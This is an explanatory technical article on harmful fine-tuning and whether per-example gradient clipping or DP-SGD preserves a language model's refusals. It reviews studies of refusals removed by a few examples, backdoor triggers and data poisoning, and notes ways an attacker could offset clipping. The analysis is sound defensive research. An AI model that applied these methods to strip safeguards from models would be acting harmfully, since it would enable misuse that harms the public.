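# Does limiting each example's influence during fine-tuning protect a language model's safety behaviour?

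## How a few fine-tuning examples can remove a model's refusals

Harmful fine-tuning is the further training of a safety-trained language model on data that weakens its safety behaviour, mainly its refusal of harmful requests. An attacker may do this deliberately, or a well-meaning user may do it without noticing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that fine-tuning on ten examples could remove most of a commercial chat model's refusals, although developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training.

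If ten examples can remove a model's refusals, each one seems to have too much influence over the model, and capping the influence of any single example might reduce the damage. Privacy researchers already have two methods for this. Per-example clipping shrinks any contribution above a fixed size, and DP-SGD clips and then adds random noise. But they designed DP-SGD to stop a model from revealing individual training records, which is a different goal from preserving its refusals.

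### Fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model is a very large formula for predicting text, with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which teaches it to continue text of every kind, including dangerous text. They then train it to refuse harmful requests. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers, including polite refusals of harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Both methods change the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, and nothing prevents later training from changing them again.

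Fine-tuning starts from that finished model and a smaller dataset, typically pairs of a user's message and the answer the model ought to give. The training program takes a small batch of examples and computes a per-example gradient for each: a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows which way and how strongly to shift the parameters so that the example's answer becomes more probable. It averages these gradients and moves the parameters a short distance:

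$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, B for the number of examples in the batch, gᵢ for the gradient of example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. The minus sign is there because gradients, by convention, point toward worse predictions. One such move is a gradient step, and one pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, so a dataset of 1,000 examples in batches of ten takes 100 steps per epoch. The formula doesn't limit the length of any gradient, so a single example with a very long gradient can dominate its batch.

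Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, for each weight matrix W₀ that it adapts. The model then uses W₀ + (α/r)BA in place of W₀, where α is a scaling constant and r, the rank, is a small number such as 16. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA restricts the form that the total change can take, but it doesn't limit one example's share of that change.

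### How researchers measure lost refusals

The usual test is simple. Researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and count the answers that help. Another language model generally does the judging, since the lists run to hundreds of requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), a study of damage from harmless data, gives the standard definition of the attack success rate:

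$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{the judge rates the model's answer to } x \text{ unsafe}\right]$$

H is the list of requests, and the bracket equals 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. A safety-trained model should score close to zero. Researchers use the name even when there is no attack.

Studies differ in what they count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful score. Other studies also count less harmful answers, so two models with a 50% rate in different papers may not be equally unsafe.

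The measurements are also noisy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. They tested the resulting models on SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through the same harmless dataset, one small Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. If a defence appears to lower compliance by five or ten points in a single run, the drop may therefore come from the seed instead of the defence.

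Testing a model only on plain harmful requests can miss some damage. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests only when a few chosen words followed them. The model gave fully harmful answers to 4.2% of the plain requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with the words added. This kind of planted trigger is called a backdoor. A defence may work well against backdoors but badly against a general loss of refusals, or the reverse.

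### The 2023 finding

Qi and colleagues used the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's paid service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, which Meta had released openly. They trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, then tested it on the 330 test requests, none of which had appeared in the training data.

| Model | Harmfulness rate before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
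|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The first ten examples did most of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the next ninety added about three points. The ten-example run cost less than 20 cents. The test requests were new to the models, so the models had learned a general readiness to comply, not just the particular answers in the training data.

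In the ten-example run with Llama-2, the batch size was ten, so each of the five gradient steps averaged over the same ten harmful examples, with no benign examples to counteract them. This matters for per-example limits because the result shows how little training it takes to remove refusals, but not that a single harmful example can outweigh many harmless ones.

Examples with no harmful content can also remove refusals. In a further experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten such examples, which were conversations written to make the model put obedience first. The harmfulness rate reached 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten conversations.

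Fine-tuning on ordinary data also weakened refusals, though less severely. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers that developers use to make models more helpful. One epoch on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% and Llama-2's from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 4.5% to 23.9% and Llama-2's from 0.6% to 12.1%. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened refusals further, which Qi and colleagues thought might be because the updates were larger and less stable. This gives some support to the idea of protecting refusals by keeping updates small, although it concerns the size of whole updates rather than one example's share of them.

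The commercial half of this experiment can no longer be repeated on the original model, because OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. According to the same page, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after January 6, 2027.

### Newer models

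Newer models also have the weakness that Qi and colleagues found. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on 300 harmful pairs for two epochs, then tested them on requests for malicious code. Fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 52% to 95%. The starting figure is high partly because the original models already helped with many of these requests, and partly because Tian and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more out of 5 as a success. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 8% to 98% on the test where it had started lowest.

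There is now much broader evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with up to 32 billion parameters on five benign datasets, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them. When asked how to rob a bank, Llama-3.1-8B refused before fine-tuning but began planning the robbery after 200 steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples.

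The effect depended heavily on the training data. LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 points. School mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset) and medical exam questions mostly had little effect on refusals, except in OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics data raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. On the three general instruction datasets, this rose to 34% to 59% after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning.

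*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss in two models after LoRA training on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset. Cao and colleagues had found almost no safety loss when they trained one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same data. Different training settings may explain the discrepancy, but a dataset's name doesn't reliably show whether it is safe to train on.

Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. It worked as well on all 138 of them as on the original, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Tian and colleagues found something similar in models trained on harmful data, though they trained a new classifier for each model. Fine-tuning removes the refusal but leaves the information that a request is harmful.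 A few steps may be enough because the model doesn't have to unlearn any knowledge.

These experiments all used fairly small open models. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* gives a second-hand account of an April 2026 evaluation of a larger open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An expert reduced the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing.

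### Three cases

Whether a per-example limit has any chance of helping depends on where the harmful influence comes from. Three cases cover most of the ground:

- Case (a): a few harmful examples sit among many benign ones that other people contributed.
- Case (b): an attacker supplies the whole dataset.
- Case (c): the data are benign, and refusals erode by accident.

*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes fine-tuning datasets by p, the share of examples that are harmful. In case (a), p is small and the attacker cannot raise it at will. In case (b), the attacker can choose any value up to 1, and in case (c), p is 0. In the measurements the paper presents, the model became more harmful as p rose, but its accuracy on the customer's own task hardly changed. A customer who checks only the task will not notice the increase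 in harmfulness.

Per-example limits appear to fit only case (a). Most of the examples are benign, the attacker controls only a handful, and a cap would stop that handful from having a disproportionate influence on the model. A company that fine-tunes on conversations from thousands of users, or on text gathered from the web, is in roughly this position.

The closest experiment on refusals shows that even a small share of harmful examples is dangerous. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, for five epochs on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 for how specific, convincing and free of refusal they were. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, with the Gemma 2 family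 as a likely exception. Bowen and colleagues were considering a single attacker who pads out a dataset to get past moderation, but the mixture is the same as in case (a). At a batch size of four, each run took 6,250 steps, and at most 500 of those steps could have included a harmful example, because each run used no more than 100 harmful examples, five times each.

In case (b), there is no majority of benign examples to outweigh the harmful ones. If every example pushes the model toward compliance, limiting the size of each example's update leaves the average direction much the same, and the attacker can often compensate for the smaller updates by using more examples or more epochs. A provider that runs the training can at least enforce the limit and cap the number of steps, but someone who downloads an open-weight model and trains it privately can leave the limit out.

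In case (c), no single example causes the damage. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, and it was far less harmful afterwards than when trained on the datasets' original answers. The damage therefore seems to come from the content or style of the answers rather than from training itself. If thousands of ordinary examples each contribute a little of it, none has an unusually large influence for a cap to limit. A cap low enough to shrink every update might still slow the damage, along with the learning the customer wanted.

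Even in case (a), limiting each example's influence may not protect the model's refusals. Bowen and colleagues used at least 25 harmful examples, all teaching the same lesson, and 25 or 100 such examples could still have a large combined effect even if each one's influence is limited.

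## What clipping each example's gradient limits

Clipping an example's gradient limits how far that example can move the model's parameters in each update that includes it. The example's effect on the finished model is a separate measure of its influence. It is the difference between that model and the one the same training would have produced without the example. This second measure is the relevant one for safety, because whether the model still refuses harmful requests depends on the finished model.

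### Share of an update and effect on the finished model

In the update formula, example i's share of the step is the parameter change −(η/B)gᵢ, and the shares add up to the whole step. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses this to divide each training step among its examples, but adds that an example's influence also depends on what else is in the batch. Gradients reinforce each other when they point the same way and cancel when they point in opposite directions.

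Measuring an example's effect on the finished model requires training twice, once with the example and once without it, so researchers usually estimate the effect. It can differ greatly from the effect of a single gradient step on that example. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier on pictures of clothing. They ranked its training examples by what a single gradient step on each would do, and again by how the fully trained classifier would shift if the example counted slightly more. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated.

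In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch. In 24 of them, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536, and kept everything else identical to a run without the replacement. The replacement changed that batch's gradient by a little over 2% of its length. By the end of training, however, the weights differed from those of the unmodified run by as much as 44% of the distance between two runs with different random seeds.

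The models' behaviour changed much less than their weights. Fifty steps after the replacement, models that had seen a passage of ordinary prose predicted it measurably better than models that had seen a different passage in its place. By the final step, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect this advantage, nor any difference in how well the models predicted other text. A small share of one update can therefore lead to a large change in the weights that leaves behaviour almost the same. Fine-tuning is much shorter than this training, so the effect of a harmful example has less time to fade.

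### The clipping formula and DP-SGD

Per-example clipping sets a maximum length C for every gradient. The length of a gradient g, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula is:

$$\text{clip}(g) = g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

If the gradient is no longer than C, the factor is 1 and the gradient stays the same. If it is longer, the formula shrinks every entry in the same proportion so that the length is exactly C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to a twentieth of its length, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. Clipping never changes the gradient's direction, so a clipped example still pushes the model's weights the same way, but less strongly.

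According to *Differentially Private Learning with Per-Sample Adaptive Clipping* (2022), gradient lengths within one batch may differ by orders of magnitude, in which case the examples with short gradients have little effect on the average.

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard form of DP-SGD. Each training step runs as follows:

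1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N training examples with probability B/N, so that B is the average batch size.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add random noise to every entry of the sum, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by B, and move the parameters by η times the result.

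In one line:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \text{clip}(g_i) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The last term is the noise, and the I in it means that each parameter gets its own independent draw. The noise grows with C because C is the most that one example can add to the sum. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, explains that this scaling makes the noise large enough to mask any single clipped example.

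Suppose that B = 100, C = 1 and σ = 1. One example can move the average by at most 0.01, and the noise in each parameter of the average also has a standard deviation of 0.01. For a LoRA matrix pair with 131,000 trainable numbers, the noise vector has a length of about 3.6, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at every step and largely cancels out, while the useful direction stays similar from step to step.

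Computing a separate gradient for each example is the slowest part of DP-SGD. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) describes a shortcut for language models. The program first computes only the length of each example's gradient, one layer at a time. It then multiplies each example's loss, the measure of its prediction error, by min(1, C/‖g‖) and computes a single gradient for the whole batch. This gives the same sum of clipped gradients without storing a full gradient for every example.

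### Batch clipping in ordinary training

Many ordinary training programs also use "gradient clipping", but they usually mean batch clipping, which averages the gradients first and then shrinks the average if it is too long. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) defines both methods side by side. Written as averages, they are:

$$\hat{g}_{\text{batch}} = \bar{g} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \bar{g} \rVert}\right), \qquad \hat{g}_{\text{per-example}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

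Batch clipping limits the size of ḡ, the plain average of the batch's gradients. This prevents an oversized step from destabilizing training, but it doesn't limit any one example's share of the average. Abadi and colleagues remark that batch clipping usually suffices when privacy isn't the aim.

Take a batch of eight gradients that all point the same way, seven of length 1 and one of length 20. Their average has length 27/8, or about 3.4. With C = 1, the two methods give these results:

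| Method | Long gradient's part of the average | Each short gradient's part | Long gradient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 2.50 | 0.125 | 74% |
| Batch clipping | 0.74 | 0.037 | 74% |
| Per-example clipping | 0.125 | 0.125 | 12.5% |

Batch clipping shrinks the whole step, but the long gradient still makes up 74% of it. Per-example clipping reduces that gradient's share to one eighth, the same as every other example's.

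In *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*, Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020) found that an earlier project on private training had mistakenly clipped each batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Clipping the average doesn't give each example the promised privacy protection. The project's results may still have been correct because it used batches of one example, where the two methods are identical.

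Per-example and batch clipping also give different results in training without an attacker. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, trained an image classifier with 100 categories. Its test accuracy was 58.0% without clipping, 58.8% with batch clipping and 64.6% with per-example clipping. Batch clipping was active for only about 0.13% of the gradients, and the other thresholds they tried didn't work better. They suggest that per-example clipping helped by controlling a few examples with very large gradients. It also made training about 1.3 times slower than batch clipping, and on a GPT-2 language model the extra time outweighed the gain.

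Many training programs build a large batch from several small ones that fit into memory, and clip the combined gradient once at the end. Nobile and Grohs found that clipping each small batch's gradient instead slightly improved GPT-2 with almost no overhead. Their small batches held eight sequences. With one sequence in each, the method would be per-example clipping, so someone who already fine-tunes one example at a time could adopt it with little overhead.

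### Five harmful examples in a batch of 100

Suppose a batch of 100 examples contains five harmful ones. Their gradients all have length 8 and point in the same direction, toward compliance. The other 95 examples are benign, and their gradients have length 1 and point in unrelated directions.

Without clipping, the harmful examples contribute 5 × 8 / 100 = 0.40 to the average gradient. Clipping at C = 1 reduces this to 5 × 1 / 100 = 0.05 and leaves the benign gradients unchanged because they are already short enough. The harmful examples' share of the batch's summed gradient lengths falls from 30% to 5%, the same as their share of the examples.

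In a single step, clipping reduces the harmful part of the average gradient from four times the benign part to half of it. The benign part is small because unrelated gradients mostly cancel. The sum of the 95 benign gradients has length √95, or about 9.7, and contributes only about 0.10 to the average.

If every batch has the same mixture, the harmful movement overtakes the benign movement at about the fourth step, even with clipping. The harmful part pushes in the same direction at every step, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps T. The benign parts partly cancel one another and grow only with √T. After 100 steps, leaving out the learning rate, the benign movement has a length of about 1, while the harmful movement has a length of 40 without clipping and 5 with it. Clipping therefore makes the harmful movement eight times slower, so 800 clipped steps go as far toward compliance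 as 100 unclipped ones.

DP-SGD's noise is also too small to stop this push. With σ = 1, the noise along the compliance direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, which grows to 0.1 over 100 steps, compared with a harmful movement of 5.

In real batches, benign gradients must share some direction, or the model would learn nothing from them, and harmful gradients usually get shorter as the model learns the harmful examples. Some benign examples may also teach refusal. If six of these had gradients of length 1 pointing directly against the harmful ones, they would outweigh the five clipped harmful examples, but without clipping it would take more than 40. Clipping may therefore be more useful when the dataset also contains refusals.

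The calculation also assumes that harmful gradients are unusually long. If they had length 1, they would contribute 0.05 with or without clipping. An attacker may be able to craft examples whose gradients are close to this length. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020) found in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* that clipping made existing poisoning attacks on classifiers much less effective, but that they could design attacks with smaller gradients that clipping affected less.

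Now suppose all 100 examples are harmful, and their gradients have the same length and direction as before. The average gradient has length 8 without clipping and length 1 with it, but its direction is the same, so clipping only makes the step smaller. In plain gradient descent, an attacker can make up for this by raising the learning rate eightfold or training for about eight times as many steps. The ten-example run on Llama-2 by Qi and colleagues was close to this situation, since every batch contained only harmful examples.

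Harmless data can produce the same push toward compliance. Suppose each of 100 ordinary examples has a gradient of length 1, with a component of 0.05 toward compliance. The average gradient then has a component of 0.05 toward compliance, the same as with the five clipped harmful examples. Clipping at C = 1 changes none of these gradients. Lowering C to 0.5 would halve the component toward compliance, but it would also halve the rest of each gradient, which carries everything else the examples teach.

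### Choosing C, and normalized clipping

*Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off in choosing the clipping threshold C. If C is too large, clipping has little effect and DP-SGD has to add more noise. If C is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient and slows learning.

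Small limits often work best. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Automatic Clipping* that the best private results for the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa used C = 0.1. In the GPT-2 text-generation experiments, every gradient exceeded the limit at every step. Clipping therefore gave all the gradients the same length, C, regardless of their original lengths.

Bu and colleagues therefore propose normalized clipping, which removes the need to choose C:

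$$\text{clip}_{\text{norm}}(g) = \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert + \gamma}$$

The constant γ, 0.01 by default, preserves a little information about each gradient's original length. Gradients of length 8 and 0.1, which differ by a factor of 80, are rescaled to 0.999 and 0.91, a difference of about 10%.

Normalization removes the extra influence a harmful example gets from a long gradient, but it also strengthens short gradients. In ordinary training, an example has less effect as the model learns it, because its gradient gets shorter. With normalized clipping, an example the model has mostly learned, whether it is harmful or teaches refusal, keeps almost its full influence until its gradient is about as short as γ.

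### Why Adam can undo a smaller step

The calculations so far use plain gradient descent, in which a gradient half as long produces a step half as long. Most language-model training uses Adam or a close relative, which adjusts the size of the step automatically. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed it to keep two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is:

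$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Multiplying every gradient by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so Adam's update, which is proportional to m/√v, doesn't change. In the batch of 100 harmful examples, clipping divides every gradient by 8, so Adam makes the same update as it would without clipping, and the attacker doesn't need to change the learning rate.

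Schwabedal and colleagues applied this argument to private training. Once the clipping limit C is smaller than every gradient in the run, lowering it further makes no difference under Adam. Their image generators performed about equally well with C = 0.1 and C = 1. Bu and colleagues proved a similar result for gradients that are normalized and then multiplied by C. C cancels out in Adam, while in plain gradient descent doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, apart from an adjustment to weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero.

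Adam receives only the batch's average gradient, after clipping has equalized the examples, so it can't restore a long gradient's share. In the mixed batch, the harmful examples still contribute 0.05 instead of 0.40. But Adam rescales each parameter's update separately. If only the harmful examples move a parameter, clipping makes its gradient eight times smaller, and Adam then makes the step as large as it would have been without clipping. Harmful and benign examples probably affect many of the same parameters, so Adam is likely to undo only part of the benefit of clipping.

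DP-SGD's noise weakens Adam's tendency to undo clipping. *DP-AdamBC* (Tang, Shpilevskiy and Lécuyer, 2023) showed that the noise adds (σC/B)² to every parameter's v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping threshold and B the batch size. Under typical privacy settings, this term is much larger than the part of v that comes from the data. Adam then divides every parameter's step by nearly the same number and behaves much like plain gradient descent with momentum (a running average of past steps). *On Design Principles for Private Adaptive Optimizers* (Ganesh, McMahan and Thakurta, 2025) describes the same behaviour. As a result, Adam no longer fully restores the clipped step of a parameter that only harmful examples move. Lowering C still gives no extra protection once every gradient exceeds it, because the noise and the clipped gradients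 shrink in proportion.

### Why clipping alone gives no guarantee for the finished model

Clipping sets an exact limit on how much one example can change the parameters in one step of plain gradient descent. If two runs start with the same parameters and use the same batch, except that one batch lacks one example, their parameters after the step can differ by at most ηC/B. With C = 1, B = 100 and a learning rate of 0.01, this limit is 0.0001.

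The limit doesn't cover an example's effect on later steps. Once the two runs have slightly different parameters, even the examples they share produce different gradients, and these differences may shrink or grow as training continues. Clipping limits the length of each later gradient, but not how much it changes because of the earlier example. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the two runs used identical data after step 200, yet their weights kept moving apart for thousands of steps.

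Clipping also limits how far plain gradient descent can move the parameters. Each step has a length of at most ηC, where η is the learning rate and C is the clipping threshold, so T steps can move the parameters at most ηCT. This limit is on the combined effect of the whole dataset, and a model may stop refusing harmful requests well within that distance.

Jagielski and colleagues state that clipping alone gives no formal privacy guarantee. Differential privacy requires that adding or removing one example barely changes the probabilities of the possible finished models, and ε measures how large that change can be. Without added noise, training with the same random choices, such as batch order, produces one exact set of parameters with the example and usually a different set without it. Even a tiny difference can reveal whether the example was present, so ε has no finite bound.

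Adding noise only once, to the final parameters, would require a bound on how far one example could have moved them. Abadi and colleagues explain that a useful bound is generally not available, and that adding enough noise for the worst case would make the model useless. DP-SGD therefore adds noise at every step, where clipping bounds each example's contribution, and adds up the privacy loss across steps. The total remains valid even though each step starts from parameters that earlier examples have already changed.

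## What differential privacy guarantees about a fine-tuned model's behaviour

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. One such outcome is a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests, so DP also limits how much a single harmful example can raise the probability of that outcome. The protection depends on the privacy parameter ε and on how likely the same training would be to damage refusals without that example.

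### The definition

DP-SGD chooses its batches and noise at random, so before a run starts, every set of possible models has some probability of containing the model the run will produce. Dwork and Roth (2014) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that these probabilities come from the algorithm's random choices, so the guarantee needs no assumption about how the data arose.

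Write M(D) for the model that a training algorithm M produces from a dataset D. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) explains that one example can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718, and add at most δ. An ε of 0.1 allows a rise of about 10%, an ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of almost 3,000. If δ is 0, the guarantee is called pure DP. DP-SGD can't achieve this with normally distributed noise, so its users choose a small δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues write in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) that δ is often smaller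 than one divided by the number of training examples. They also warn that ε values for different δ aren't comparable, because a realistic algorithm with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

"Differ in one example" has two common meanings. In some guarantees, D′ has one example more or fewer than D, and in others, one of D's examples is replaced. If a guarantee covers only adding or removing an example, replacing a benign example with a harmful one counts as two changes.

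### The limit for one harmful example

To apply the definition to refusals, take a fixed list of harmful requests and choose a threshold x, such as 10%. Let S be the set of all models that comply with more than x of the requests. Let p₀ be the probability that private training on the clean data produces a model in S, and p₁ the same probability after one example has changed. Then

$$p_1 \le e^{\varepsilon} p_0 + \delta$$

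The guarantee holds even if the model's answers or the judge's ratings are partly random, because the test doesn't use the training data. It also holds for outcomes that nobody tests, such as a hidden trigger that switches off refusals.

Suppose that training on the clean data produces an unsafe model once in 1,000 runs, so p₀ = 0.001, and that δ = 10⁻⁵. The limit on p₁ rises quickly with ε:

| ε | Limit on p₁ |
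|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.0027 |
| 3 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2.98, so no limit at all |

At ε = 1, one harmful example can raise the chance of an unsafe model from 10 in 10,000 (p₀) to at most about 27 in 10,000. Above an ε of about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1/p₀, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the probability.

A second inequality comes from applying the definition to the opposite outcome, in which the model stays at or below the threshold:

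$$p_1 \le 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1 - p_0 - \delta)$$

At ε = 8, this gives 0.9997, so the guarantee would permit a single example to raise the probability of an accident from one in a thousand to nearly 1. There may be no example that could do this to a model trained with DP-SGD, because the limit has to hold for every algorithm with the same ε and δ, including the worst. For one DP-SGD configuration, the ε and δ alone would allow one example to raise an outcome's probability from 10% to 99.95%, while a fuller calculation by Gomez and colleagues put the maximum at 61%.

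The inequality also gives a lower bound on ε when the effect of an example is known. If one harmful example raised the chance of an unsafe model from 0.001 to 0.02, the training algorithm's ε would have to be at least about 3. Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning attacks this way to measure how much privacy DP-SGD provides in practice.

### Ma, Zhu and Hsu's theorem on poisoning

The idea that differentially private algorithms tolerate some corrupted data is older than its use against poisoning. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) calls it folklore and traces it to a 2009 paper by Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei. A blog post, *Differential privacy and data poisoning*, suggested using differential privacy to protect services such as Netflix from fake ratings. It also raised the objection that the attacker decides how many fake accounts to create. The defence is therefore more plausible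 where creating each account takes money or effort.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned the idea into a theorem about poisoned training data. Their attacker knows the whole dataset, the training algorithm and the distribution of its noise, but not the noise that the algorithm will draw. The attacker may change, add or delete up to k examples. A cost function C gives each finished model a number, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. Because training is random, the attacker tries to minimize the average cost over possible runs:

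$$J(D) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C(M(D))\,\right]$$

If the algorithm satisfies pure DP and the cost is never negative, then for any poisoned dataset D̃ that differs from D in at most k examples,

$$J(\tilde{D}) \ge e^{-k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

The proof uses the fact that the average of a non-negative quantity equals the integral, over every level a from 0 upward, of the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Differential privacy applies to every outcome, including the cost exceeding a, so changing one example can divide that probability by at most e^ε. Because this holds at every level, the change can also divide the average cost by at most e^ε. For k changes, Ma and colleagues go from D to D̃ one example at a time, and the average cost falls by at most a factor of e^ε at each step.

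An attacker who wants to divide the average cost by τ must therefore change at least this many examples:

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \log \tau$$

Reducing the cost to a tenth of its original value takes at least 24 examples at ε = 0.1 and at least three at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the theorem doesn't rule out the same reduction with one example.

A matching result for costs that are never positive, J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε)·J(D), is more useful for refusals. Suppose that models trained on the clean data refuse 98% of harmful requests on average and comply with the other 2%. The attacker wants fewer refusals, so the cost can be the share of requests that the model refuses. With one changed example and ε = 1, the theorem then guarantees an average refusal rate of at least 36%. The same attacker's cost can also be defined as minus the share of requests that the model complies with. The matching result then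 guarantees that average compliance is at most 5.4%, which means a refusal rate of at least 94.6%. This second guarantee is much tighter because it multiplies the 2% compliance rate by about 2.7, while the first divides the 98% refusal rate by the same factor.

DP-SGD needs the version for δ above 0, which is weaker. It requires a cost that never exceeds some maximum size C̄. For costs that are never negative, it reads:

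$$J(\tilde{D}) \ge \max\left\{ e^{-k\varepsilon}\left(J(D) + \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right) - \frac{\bar{C}\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\; 0 \right\}$$

Under pure DP (δ = 0), the attacker can never reduce a positive average cost to exactly 0. When δ is above 0, the theorem does not rule this out once the attacker changes enough examples. After one changed example, the average compliance rate is at most e^ε times the clean rate, plus δ, which is the same form as the limit on p₁. The printed proof of the theorem for non-positive costs has a wrong sign in an exponent, but the result is correct.

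### Attacks on two private learners

Ma and colleagues then attacked two private training methods, neither of which is DP-SGD. Objective perturbation adds a random term to the function that training minimizes. Output perturbation trains normally, then adds noise to the final parameters. The small linear models they used were logistic regression, which sorts items into two classes, and ridge regression, which predicts a number.

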